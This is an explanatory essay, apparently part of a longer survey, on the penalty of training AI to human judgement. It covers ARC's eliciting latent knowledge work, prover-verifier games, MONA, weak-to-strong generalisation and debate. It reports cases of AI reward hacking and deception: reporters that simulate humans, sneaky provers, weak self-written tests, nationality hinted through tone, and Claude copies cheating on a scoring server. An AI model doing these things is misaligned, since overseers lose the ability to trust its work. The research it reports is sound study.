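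2. A search uses these models to look for Z*. People keep judging the texts that the search is currently considering, and the models keep learning from them.
3. People use Z* to label a random sample of the new photographs.
4. A final model learns from those labels and labels the remaining photographs.

Suppose a person gives the wolf rule a prior probability of 1 in 10 and the snow rule 1 in 100,000. Suppose also that, using either rule, the person gives the correct label a probability of 95% for every photograph in the first set. The sums are then equal, and the wolf rule scores higher by log₂ 10,000, or about 13.3 bits.

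The data can still outweigh the person's prior. Suppose the labels did depend on the snow, and the first set included photographs on which the two rules disagreed. If the snow rule gave the correct label a probability of 95% on each of these photographs and the wolf rule gave it 5%, each one would favour the snow rule by about 4.2 bits, so four would be enough.

A person only has to look at one photograph at a time, so the same method could in principle work with more data than any human could read. For the pump maker, Z might describe the signs that a customer is about to leave, and the manager would use that description to judge one old contract at a time. But every candidate for Z needs a judgement on every contract, so simulated humans have to do nearly all the judging.

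The models have a relatively easy job, though, because each only has to imitate people on the same kinds of examples it learned from. People use Z* to generalize from the old photographs to the new ones.

One reader asked how imitative generalisation differed from training a system to predict the future and explain its reasoning, with a penalty for explanations that sound suspicious. Such a system could make its prediction for one reason and give another. In imitative generalisation, the people making the predictions learn about the data only through the text Z. If Z left out the useful patterns, their predictions would be poor and Z would get a low score.

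### What the text has to contain

A few pages of notes won't make the manager as good as someone who has spent years studying the contracts. Christiano expected that Z might need to be as large as a library, and that people would consult it using amplification or debate. For example, two models could debate whether a customer will leave, assuming everything in Z is true and citing only the relevant passages. Consulting Z this way would have the same weaknesses as those methods, including obfuscated arguments.

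Some knowledge is also hard to put into words. Barnes points out that showing someone examples of a breed is probably much easier than describing it. A blind person labelling photographs from written instructions would have to calculate where the edges were, pixel by pixel. It is even less clear how to write instructions that help a person predict how proteins fold.

Z could instead be a neural network with notes on what its parts do. With notes such as "this neuron detects ears" and "this one detects a fluffy coat", even the blind person could use the network to recognise a husky. But a note could wrongly label the snow detector a husky detector and still fit the first set of photographs just as well. Whoever judges Prior(Z) would have to notice that this "husky detector" does not depend on ears, tail or coat.

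About a year after proposing the method, Christiano came to think that Z would have to reflect the structure of the network that developers would otherwise train. *Notes on Learning the Prior* (2022) suggests that the method might then become something like microscope AI, in which people train a network, study what it has learned and use that knowledge themselves, without letting the network act. Both approaches depend on people being able to understand what is inside a network.

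### Misleading texts and rare failures

The search for Z* also creates a new way to fool the simulated human. It picks the text with the highest predicted score, which could be one that the simulation overrates. Christiano accepted that an image classifier trained by his method would still be vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are images altered to fool a classifier, because it would still be an imperfect copy of people's judgements. Step 2 helps by having people check the texts that the search is considering, but it can't help with a text that fools the people too.

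Finding Z* may also be much harder than training an ordinary network, because nobody can improve a sentence by small numerical adjustments. Christiano suggested having people propose texts, training a model to imitate their proposals, and searching among the texts this model could produce.

Even if all of this worked, the method would only make the final model accurate on average. One reader imagined a model that learns from 100,000 human answers and then handles 1 million similar questions. If it gave catastrophic answers at random, at a rate of one in a million, it would have a 90% chance of getting through training without giving one, and a 63% chance of giving at least one in use. Christiano agreed that rare failures needed a separate solution. He thought his method was still necessary, because without it developers wouldn't know which answers were good even on average.

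### How plausible is a whole library?

Irving, Shah and Hubinger raised another difficulty in 2022. Someone has to estimate Prior(Z) for the whole of Z, but a person can only think about a few statements at once. *Notes on Learning the Prior* works through the problem.

The most direct reading of Prior(Z) is the probability that every statement in Z is true. If Z contains 1,000 independent statements and each has a 99% chance of being true, the probability that all of them are true is about 0.004%. If the 1,000 statements are rewordings of one another, it is still 99%. So this probability depends on how the statements are related, and in a large Z nobody can examine all the relationships.

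Sorting the statements into separate topics wouldn't solve this. A language model can turn a sentence about huskies into one about ripe tomatoes through a long series of small changes. Each sentence in the series is closely related to its neighbours, so there is no obvious place to draw a line between topics. The researchers call this the problem of the "smooth prior".

Irving considered estimating the probability of all of Z from small groups of its statements, but this can fail even with a four-sided die. For a single roll, the statements "it is 1 or 2", "it is 1 or 3" and "it is 1 or 4" each have a probability of 1/2, and any two are true together with a probability of 1/4. All three are true if the roll is 1, which also has a probability of 1/4. If the third statement is instead "it is 2 or 3", the probabilities for single statements and pairs stay the same, but the three statements can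 never all be true. A dishonest debater who showed the judge only pairs could therefore make an impossible Z look plausible.

The search may not need an exact figure, since it mostly depends on whether a change makes Z more or less plausible. Irving and Shah thought the next step was to understand when estimates from small groups fail, so that developers could allow a safety margin or rule out arguments that exploit the failures. *Notes on Learning the Prior* also quotes Barnes as saying in 2021 that researchers had no version that seemed likely to work, though the direction seemed right.

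### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) instead looks for ways to get the knowledge from the model. The report came from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies the theory of alignment.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" gives the example of an AI system that protects a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. Part of the system, the predictor, takes a sequence of actions and predicts what the vault's camera will show. People rate the predicted videos, and the system searches for actions that lead to videos they like. Many of the actions are too complicated for people to follow. One plan might stop a thief, while another might let the thief put a screen showing the diamond in front of the camera, and the two videos would look the same.

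The predictor must have worked out what would happen to the camera, since it correctly predicted the picture. ARC therefore proposes adding a "reporter", which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. The developers can train the reporter on simple cases where people are sure of the answer. They want it to become the first of these two reporters:

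- **The direct translator** finds what the predictor has worked out about the diamond and puts it into human terms.
- **The human simulator** takes only the actions and the predicted video, works out what a person would believe after seeing them, and gives that as the answer.

The direct translator and the human simulator give identical answers whenever people can tell what happened, so developers can't use the training data to tell them apart. When a plan fools the camera, the direct translator reports the theft, while the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe. This is a concrete version of the contrast between Christiano's M* and BAD, and labelling mistakes favour the human simulator just as they favour BAD. Developers build a simulated human on purpose in amplification and debate, but here training may produce one when they wanted a direct translator.

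A good reporter would give the overseer much of what universality requires. ARC's narrower goal covers only plain questions about the world, such as where the diamond is. The reporter fails if it gives a clearly wrong answer when the model knows better. ARC also wants the solution to work regardless of how the predictor reasons, and to need little more computation than training the predictor alone.

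### Why more knowledgeable labellers may not be enough

Christiano and colleagues consider three ways of trying to solve the problem with better training data. For each one, they look for a case where it would fail.

In the first proposal, a person operates the vault, tries to fool other people and then labels what really happened. The operator might exploit one of a hundred possible software flaws, and an observer would probably miss it. But a reporter could simulate a more careful observer who checks all hundred. That reporter would do well in training but still miss an attack based on physics that no human understands.

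The second proposal is to use amplification, debate or a similar method to teach people more about the world. Even if the AI helpers were honest and safe, this might take too much computation. Training a network to predict how proteins fold could take much less computation than training one to explain why they fold that way. If teaching people everything the predictor has learned took far more computation than training it did, the method wouldn't be competitive.

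The third proposal is imitative generalisation, which might find the best model of the world that people could use, without requiring them to discover it by ordinary science. But that model might describe only atoms and contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond" or "thief". People could then use it to predict the video without knowing whether the diamond was in the room. ARC uses the term "ontology identification" for the task of matching the model's concepts to human ones.

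Christiano gave a similar example on AXRP. A system that models the world as atoms can easily search for the action that leaves the fewest atoms in a room. If someone asks it to make people happy, it may search for the action that makes people look happy on camera. It can still hold a conversation about happiness, because it can predict what people would say.

ARC doesn't think it very likely that the mismatch will be as clean as a model reasoning about atoms while people reason about objects. It worries more about messy differences that no one could describe neatly, and sees signs of these in the parts of language models that researchers don't understand. ARC wants to be ready for the ontology problem, but its report doesn't show that real models will have it.

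### Rewarding the right kind of reporter

If the data can't distinguish the two reporters, training might still favour the direct translator if complicated reporters are penalised. The human simulator has to contain a model of a whole person, while the direct translator only has to locate each concept in the predictor. But the predictor could keep growing while the model of the person stays the same size, so for a large enough predictor, the translation might take longer to describe than the person.

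A second idea uses the order of the predictor's calculations. The predictor might compute that a thief has taken the diamond before it computes what the camera will show. The direct translator could then answer from the earlier calculations, whereas the human simulator needs the predicted video. So the developers could penalise a reporter for using later parts of the calculation.

The counterexample is a thief who tampers with the camera first and will take the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the thief controls the camera, it is clear that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet whether the thief will take it. The penalty therefore rewards the wrong behaviour, because a reporter can finish sooner if it answers "safe" as soon as it knows either that the diamond is safe or that people will think so.

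Developers could also compare answers across many situations. Suppose two break-ins are nearly identical, but people can see the tampering in only one. A reporter that mentions tampering only in that case looks suspicious. However, a bad reporter could produce made-up answers that pass every consistency check, and if the predictor is complicated enough, this might still be easier than translating. Christiano and colleagues say this last argument is far from conclusive, and they leave open the possibility that some check would make honesty the easiest strategy.

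In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited other people to submit proposals. *ELK prize results* (2022) reports that ARC received 197, of which 32 won prizes of $5,000 to $20,000. Another 24 received $1,000 each, bringing the total to $274,000. The winning proposals survived the counterexamples ARC had already listed, but ARC had found new counterexamples to the main families of winning proposals.

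One prizewinner suggested that small changes in the world should lead to small changes in the answers. A thief might put up a screen in front of the camera in one second, then on later attempts in half a second and a quarter, until it goes up between two frames. Hardly anything has changed between the last two attempts, but the human simulator switches from "stolen" to "safe". Developers could penalise such jumps when the predictor's internal state has barely changed. This fails if the predictor stores its knowledge as something like sentences, because adding the word "not" is a small change to a sentence but completely changes the honest answer.

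The most common winning idea was to reward answers that helped a second AI system with some other task, such as guessing the predictor's internal state. The truth should be more useful for this than a human's mistaken belief. But the reporter could hide a code in its choice of words. If the developers prevented this, it could still hide one in its answers to questions that nobody can check.

These counterexamples show that a proposal is not guaranteed to work, though it could still work with real models. ARC chose this standard because it fears that a method could work up to human level and then break down too quickly for anyone to replace it. In 2021, Christiano estimated about a 50% chance that the worst-case problem has a solution and a 25% chance of major progress within a year. ARC has since stopped pursuing most of the approaches in the report.

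### Testing elicitation with known answers

Researchers who know something the trainers don't can test part of the problem on existing models. On AXRP, Christiano suggested having blind people train a model to describe images, or having laypeople train a model to answer questions that require expertise. Sighted people or experts who took no part in the training would then check the results.

Such a test can distinguish honest reporting from imitation of the trainers. Suppose the trainers would get 60% of the questions right, and the model has enough information to get 90% right. If the trained model gets 60% right, it may only be repeating what its trainers would believe. If it gets 75% right, it has closed half the gap between the trainers' score and what its information allows. The 90% figure is difficult to estimate because the researchers have to find out what the model knows without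 relying on its reports.

The test also doesn't cover the hardest case in ARC's report, where the predictor has no concept of a diamond. Someone has to know the test's correct answers, so the missing knowledge already fits human concepts. A method that did well on the test could still fail on such a predictor.

### ARC's programme in 2026

Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he guesses there is a 20–30% chance that existing alignment methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, and he sees ARC's work as a backup. ARC has shifted its focus from training a reporter to trying to explain mechanistically why a network behaves as it does in training. It wants to use the explanation to predict what the network will do in new situations, then train against any predicted bad behaviour.

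Such an explanation might distinguish the two videos of the vault. Normally, the predicted video shows a diamond because there is one in front of the camera. If the thief puts up a screen, the video shows a diamond for a different reason. Developers who understood the usual reason could notice that it no longer applied, even if they couldn't follow the thief's plan. Christiano gives the related example of a model that tells the truth only when it believes it is in training.

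Nobody can yet explain a large model this well. Christiano notes that people can run GPT-5.6 to measure how often it solves a certain kind of mathematics problem, but they cannot calculate that rate by analysing how the model works. He is betting that every regularity in a computation has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely, and that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network, which he thinks is less than 50% likely.

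The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a plan to monitor a model's training and detect each new piece of structure as it appears. Researchers would turn this structure into advice for an estimator, a program that calculates the model's behavior from its internal workings. Given a description of the situations the model will face, the estimator would calculate quantities that matter for safety.

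ARC judges estimators against random sampling, which means running the model on many inputs and counting the results. Sampling works badly for rare disasters. If a model does something terrible once in a million runs, you need about three million runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Knowing how the model works can reduce the effort. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* compares this to opening a combination lock when you know that the first digit is 8, which leaves a tenth of the combinations to try. ARC conjectures that every network has an explanation that lets an estimator do at least about as well as sampling for the same effort, and calls this the "matching sampling principle".

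So far, ARC has tested the idea on problems much simpler than a trained language model. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* reports fairly general methods that are competitive with sampling on several mathematical problems, including estimating the number of solutions to random logic puzzles. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* invites outsiders to improve ARC's methods for small, untrained neural networks with random weights, with a prize pool of at least $100,000. These networks contain no hidden knowledge to recover, so the challenge tests the more basic question of whether anyone can predict a network's behaviour from its workings.

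An explanation of why a trained model performs well might leave out that the model is secretly scheming, if the scheming contributes nothing to its performance in training. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* raises this problem and identifies no way to make the method explain the scheming without also putting effort into countless other irrelevant details. ARC replied in 2026 that it now has much clearer and bolder answers to most such questions, though not necessarily more comforting ones.

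Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI can do the research better than people. Including smaller benefits, he estimates that the next few years of work might reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of per cent of its current level, for example from 20% to 19.6%. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within six to twelve months.

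## What experiments show about the size of the loss

No published experiment appears to have measured the whole indirection penalty. Researchers would have to train two copies of one model on the same task with the same amount of computation, one to optimise the real goal and the other to optimise the judgement of a person with helpers, or of a model imitating that person. They would then score both copies on the real goal. This comparison is possible only on tasks where researchers can score the real goal well enough to train on it, and those tasks don't need a human judge.

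Researchers avoid this problem by choosing tasks with known answers and replacing the human with a deliberately weak judge or teacher. In the two-plan example, the company lost 15 percentage points to the manager's limits and another 2.5 to errors in predicting the manager. The experiments don't separate these two losses as clearly, but each gives some idea of how large one of them can be.

### Copying Go experts

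The oldest evidence concerns imitation and comes from AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned only by playing against itself (DeepMind, 2017). Earlier versions had started from thousands of games between people. AlphaGo Zero's neural network suggests moves and estimates who will win. A search tries out the suggestions and usually finds better moves, and the network then learns to predict the search's moves and the eventual winner.

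In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to predict the moves of human experts. It predicted those moves, and the winners of professional games, better than the self-taught network did. It also played better at first, but the self-taught player was beating it within 24 hours of starting to train. By the end, the self-taught player preferred some corner openings that no human was known to have played, which a perfect model of human experts would hardly ever predict.

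A program that starts from human games can lose much less strength if it then trains to win. AlphaGo Master used the same algorithm as AlphaGo Zero but also used human games and human-designed features. It beat the strongest professionals 60–0 online. The final version of AlphaGo Zero was rated 327 Elo points higher, which implies winning about 87% of games against Master, and it won 89 out of 100. The programs also differed in other ways, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of the human games.

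These results are most relevant to the imitation version of amplification. They probably overstate its loss, because the experts had no copies of the network to consult when they chose their moves. The rules of Go also define winning exactly, so the main reason for using human judgement doesn't apply.

### Making solutions easy to check

A judge can reward a correct solution only if the judge can tell that it is correct. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) measured how much accuracy a model loses when it has to write solutions that a weaker model can check. They used grade-school mathematics problems and two OpenAI models. The larger model, the prover, was initially trained with about a thousand times as much computation as the smaller one, the verifier.

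In each round, the verifier learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The prover then trained to convince the verifier, earning rewards for correct solutions in its helpful role and incorrect ones in its sneaky role. The verifier trained on the incorrect solutions in the next round, which made the same trick less likely to work again.

For comparison, the researchers trained the same prover only to get the right answer. Its accuracy rose further, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became unintelligible. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors when judging these solutions as when judging less optimised ones. The helpful prover's solutions stayed easy to judge, but its accuracy improved only half as much. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a "legibility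 tax".

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, report final accuracies of 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the prover trained only on correctness. The 20-point difference measures the accuracy lost by training a prover to be checkable when the developers already have an answer key. The helpful prover's reward depended on the correct answer as well as the verifier's assessment, so it never had to learn from the verifier alone.

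Kirchner and colleagues also tried rewarding the prover only for the verifier's score, which is closer to ordinary training against a simulated judge. In each round they trained the prover until fewer than 20% of its answers were correct, then trained the verifier on the failures and started again. The prover's accuracy generally took longer to fall that far with each round, and with some later verifiers it had not done so after 8,000 training steps. But the verifier could learn from the failures only because the researchers knew the right answers.

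The legibility tax may be avoidable. The prover did its reasoning in the solution it wrote, so pressure to write clearly may have kept it from reasoning in the most effective way. Kirchner and colleagues suggested separating solving from explaining. Kim and Lee did so with smaller, openly available models. They trained a solver only to get correct answers, then trained a translator to rewrite each solution so that a weaker model could check it.

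| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained only for correct answers | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

This is less impressive than it looks, because accuracy could hardly fall. Training penalised the translator for changing the solver's answer, and it kept the answer 99.8% of the time. Kim and Lee didn't test whether people find the rewritten solutions easier to check, which is what matters. Their ordinary game also did unusually badly, achieving only about 27% of the solver's improvement. They suggest this may be partly because the prover couldn't reason before writing its solution.

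A translator could let the pump maker's system settle on the repricing scheme first and then look for the clearest way to explain it. If no explanation made sense to the manager, the company still couldn't use the scheme.

### Rewarding steps that an overseer approves

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an early step gets credit for rewards that arrive later. If the repricing scheme begins by rewriting the company's contracts and eventually earns £70 million, training makes the rewriting more likely, whatever the manager thought of it. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) tested a method that removes this credit. Each step receives only its immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be. The system therefore learns to make long-term plans only where the overseer can see their value.

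In one experiment, a Google model wrote ten tests for a computer program and then wrote the program. Another model checked that the tests were valid, and the first model earned reward when its program passed them. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests so simple that a bad program could pass. With MONA, it earned less reward, but its programs did better on a separate set of high-quality tests. The researchers had told the model to program badly at the start so that training had something to improve, which makes the experiment somewhat artificial.

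Here, approval led to better results than optimising the measured reward. Ordinary training was optimising a faulty measure of the goal, so this doesn't mean that the indirection penalty was negative. The experiment supports the argument that direct optimisation can do worse when the goal is specified incorrectly.

A second experiment shows more clearly what can be lost by using approval. Farquhar and colleagues invented loan applications in which an applicant's cash flow predicted the right decision 70% of the time and nationality predicted it every time. The model had to rewrite each application without mentioning nationality, then decide using only the rewritten text. With ordinary training, it learned to hint at nationality through its tone, for example by describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. This let it score higher than it could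 have without using nationality. When trained with MONA, it scored about as high as possible without that information.

The overseer wanted the model to ignore nationality, so this loss was intentional. But this kind of training could also discard a harmless pattern that the overseer didn't understand, such as one the contract model uses to predict which customers are about to leave.

Basing approval on actual results doesn't solve this. Farquhar and colleagues had a fixed copy of the model finish the loan task and used the outcome as the approval score. The model in training then learned to signal nationality to the copy. Approval protects against such tricks only if it depends on whether a step looks sensible before its results are known.

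The quality of the approval matters too. In a simple simulated world, an agent had to push one block into a hole, but it could cheat for extra reward by blocking a camera and pushing in two. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, the agent had to take more future rewards into account to finish the task reliably, which also made cheating more likely. Even with large errors, though, the researchers found a setting in which the agent did the job well without cheating.

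None of these tests included an excellent plan that the overseer wrongly rejected, so they don't measure the loss that Farquhar and colleagues worry about most. Their example of such a plan is AlphaGo's 37th move in a 2016 game against the champion Lee Sedol. Top players first took the move for a mistake and later recognised it as brilliant. A program trained with MONA would have struggled to learn it, because experts wouldn't have approved it in advance. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, whose risks they consider limited.

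### Strong models with weak teachers

In the two-plan example, a system trained to predict the manager could do better than the manager only if its prediction errors happened to fall where the manager was wrong. Experiments with weak teachers suggest that this can happen quite often.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained a small model on correct answers and then had it label new examples, often wrongly. They trained a much larger model on these labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the larger model on the correct answers, and its performance set the ceiling. They measured the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

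(student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher).

If the manager is right 75% of the time, direct optimisation reaches 90%, and a system trained on the manager's verdicts reaches 82.5%, the system has recovered half the gap. The manager's limits then lower accuracy by 7.5 points instead of 15.

On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its teacher was a model at the level of GPT-2, released in 2019. It recovered nearly 80% when the researchers encouraged it to be confident in its own answers. In the pump maker's case, recovering 80% would mean an accuracy of 87%. The results were much worse for predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, the task most like predicting the manager's ratings. No method worked consistently across tasks.

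The student can outperform its teacher because it has already learned a lot about the task, and the task itself may be easier to learn than the teacher's mistakes. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a theoretical study from 2025, proves a version of this for one kind of prediction problem. Under certain assumptions, the student outperforms the teacher by at least the amount they disagree. A student that copies its teacher perfectly does no better than the teacher, and too much training on the teacher's labels can lead the student to learn the teacher's mistakes.

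More capable models might copy those mistakes more readily. Burns and colleagues note that future models will probably be good at representing human behaviour, while the students in their experiments may have had little ability to imitate a small model's errors. A student that can easily predict its trainer is closer to Christiano's BAD, which gives whatever answer the trainer will score best. GPT-4's training data also included a great deal of writing in which people solved similar tasks well, whereas a superhuman model's training data won't include superhuman answers in the same way.

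*Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) reports an image-recognition test in which students recovered much of the gap when the teacher was nearly as good as the ceiling, but a steadily smaller share as the teacher got worse by comparison. If this holds more generally, the manager's verdicts will become less useful for training as the system becomes more capable relative to the manager.

In an April 2026 experiment, Anthropic tried to improve on these methods. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used two small Qwen models from Alibaba, a teacher with 0.5 billion parameters and a student with 4 billion. The task was again to predict which chatbot answers people prefer. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered at most 23% of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days, at a cost of about $18,000, and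 recovered 97%. The researchers also applied the best method to two other tasks.

| Method and task | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|
| Best method tuned by people, chat preferences | 0.23 |
| Claude's best method, chat preferences | 0.97 |
| The same method, checking mathematics | 0.94 |
| The same method, checking code | 0.47 |

The 0.97 is probably too high. The copies of Claude could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so they could pick methods, and even random starting points, that happened to suit the test questions. Some also cheated by changing one answer at a time and working out the correct label from the change in score. Anthropic disqualified the results it caught, but choosing among many attempts can raise a score without any cheating. The mathematics and coding results are stronger evidence, because Claude hadn't developed the method on those tasks.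 Another of Claude's methods recovered 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code.

Wen and colleagues also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 using Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by half a percentage point, which could have been chance. In its summary, Anthropic calls it Claude's most effective method, but according to the full report it was one that had recovered 0.78 on the small models, so its failure doesn't show that the method behind the 0.97 would fail at that scale. Wen and colleagues suspect they hadn't found a good way to draw out the larger model's own opinions, because they had only asked it to choose between A and B without reasoning first.

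Some of the successful methods relied less on the teacher. One searched the student's internal numbers for a signal that behaved like a judgement of which answer was better, then gave more weight to the teacher's labels that agreed with this signal. It recovered 0.93 of the gap. The method tried on Sonnet 4 estimated which of the teacher's labels were likely to be wrong and corrected them.

This is encouraging for recovering information a model already has, but it changes what human judgement contributes. A system trained this way might correctly overrule the manager about a takeover. It might also overrule the manager's score of zero for fraud, if its internal signal tracked profit rather than what the company wanted. Wen and colleagues had the correct labels, so they could see that overruling the teacher helped.

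### Does debate help the judge?

Most debate experiments measure whether the judge becomes more accurate, so they indicate how much of the manager's 15-point shortfall a debate might recover. They usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer that has a 50% chance of being right.

*Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk from 2024, describes the most common test of debate. The debaters have read a short story of 5,000 to 8,000 words, and a judge who hasn't read the story has to answer a question about it. The debaters can support their arguments with verified quotations. When the debaters were people, including half of New York University's debate team, judges did significantly better with debate than with consultancy and had a better sense of how confident to be.

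Another group got similar results in early 2024 using language models as debaters. Judges became more accurate as the debaters got better at winning. Under consultancy, more persuasive advisers made the judges less accurate, but the comparison was partly unfair because the AI judge believed its adviser about 90% of the time. A follow-up study later that year used a better-calibrated judge and trained the debaters for the task. Debate was still the only method in which stronger debaters significantly improved the judge's accuracy.

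Debate didn't help in other tests. Kirchner and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which it didn't make people with limited time more accurate on hard reading questions. Google DeepMind tested debate on closed-book exam questions, with no text to quote from and a weaker language model as the judge, and got no positive results.

In the story tests, the judge mainly lacks information that a good quotation can supply, just as a document could show the manager the rival's hidden debts. With the exam questions, the judge lacks knowledge or reasoning ability, which is closer to the manager's difficulty with the repricing scheme. But a weak model may be a poor substitute for a person, as Carro and colleagues' comparison of human and model judges suggests. Questions about a short story are also unlikely to produce the long, fragile arguments that defeated the honest side in Barnes's debates.

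A more accurate judge is only the first step, because the aim, as *Empirical Progress on Debate* points out, is to train more accurate models. The paper adds that current models aren't very good at debating or judging, and it expects debate to need about as much investment as RLHF now receives before it can produce competitive results.

### A small indirection penalty in pictures

Researchers have since rebuilt the 2018 experiment with handwritten digits to compare debate with consultancy. They divided each picture into 36 squares and let the judge see only four. In consultancy, one agent said which digit the picture showed and chose all four squares. In debate, a rival chose some of the squares to undermine the first agent's answer. The judge was a small neural network trained on many rounds of the same game, with the correct labels.

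The first agent can see the whole picture, but it gives whichever answer it predicts the judge will score highest. The gap between its accuracy and that of a network trained directly on whole pictures and correct labels is therefore close to a small-scale indirection penalty. The researchers measured this gap on digits and on pictures of clothing, which they had altered to remove simple statistical clues.

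| How the answer is chosen | Digits | Altered clothing |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained directly on correct labels | 99.2% | 97.0% |
| Consultancy | 94.4% | 75.5% |
| Debate with two turns, best version | 94.1% | 76.2% |
| Debate with four turns, best version | 88.9% | 67.5% |

Under consultancy, the loss was 4.8 percentage points for digits and 21.5 for clothing. Debate with two turns made almost no difference, and debate with four turns made the loss larger, which the researchers couldn't explain. The sizes depend heavily on the set-up, especially on how little the judge can see, so they don't indicate how large the loss would be for a language model. But the loss from using the same kind of judge can be much larger on one task than on another.

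The researchers also tested a simpler judge that had learned only from randomly chosen squares and didn't expect anyone to choose them strategically. For almost every picture, some set of four squares would lead this judge to the direct network's answer, so an agent trying to convince the judge of the truth could nearly always have succeeded. But an agent trying only to score well could sometimes do better with a false answer.

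The researchers used quantilizers to see how this changed with stronger optimisation. A quantilizer ranks the available options and chooses at random from the best few, and choosing from fewer options means optimising harder. Under consultancy, going from random choices to the single best option made the agent's answers less accurate on all six sets of pictures, by 3.1 to 22.8 points. Under debate, the change ranged from a loss of 4.0 points to a gain of 1.8.

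Debate therefore protected a naive judge from a strong optimiser. But it never did more than 2.9 points better than averaging the judge's opinion over every possible set of four squares. In these pictures, random squares usually point towards the right answer. Random pages from a rival's accounts are much less likely to reveal whether a company should buy that rival, so averaging may be a much weaker alternative to debate for real decisions.

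### Mathematics without a human judge

Mathematics in 2026 shows how far AI can get without this kind of judge. AI systems have proved famous conjectures that people had failed to prove for decades. A computer can check a formal proof, such as one written in Lean, even if no person understands why it works. Developers can therefore reward a model for finding proofs without first teaching it what mathematicians would find convincing. People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended.

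Like AlphaGo Zero, these systems show what a model can achieve when the training signal is reliable and easy to obtain. They don't show how much worse the same models would have done with human judges, because a successful proof doesn't provide that comparison. The loss might have been small, because a mathematician with a proof checker can approve a formal proof without following the argument. The pump maker's manager has no equivalent tool for the repricing scheme.

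A fairer comparison would train one copy of a model on the proof checker's verdicts and another on the verdicts of mathematicians reading ordinary written proofs. Both copies would get the same amount of computation and then attempt the same new theorems. The proof checker could also show how often the mathematicians had approved an invalid proof or rejected a valid one. No such checker exists for a five-year business strategy.
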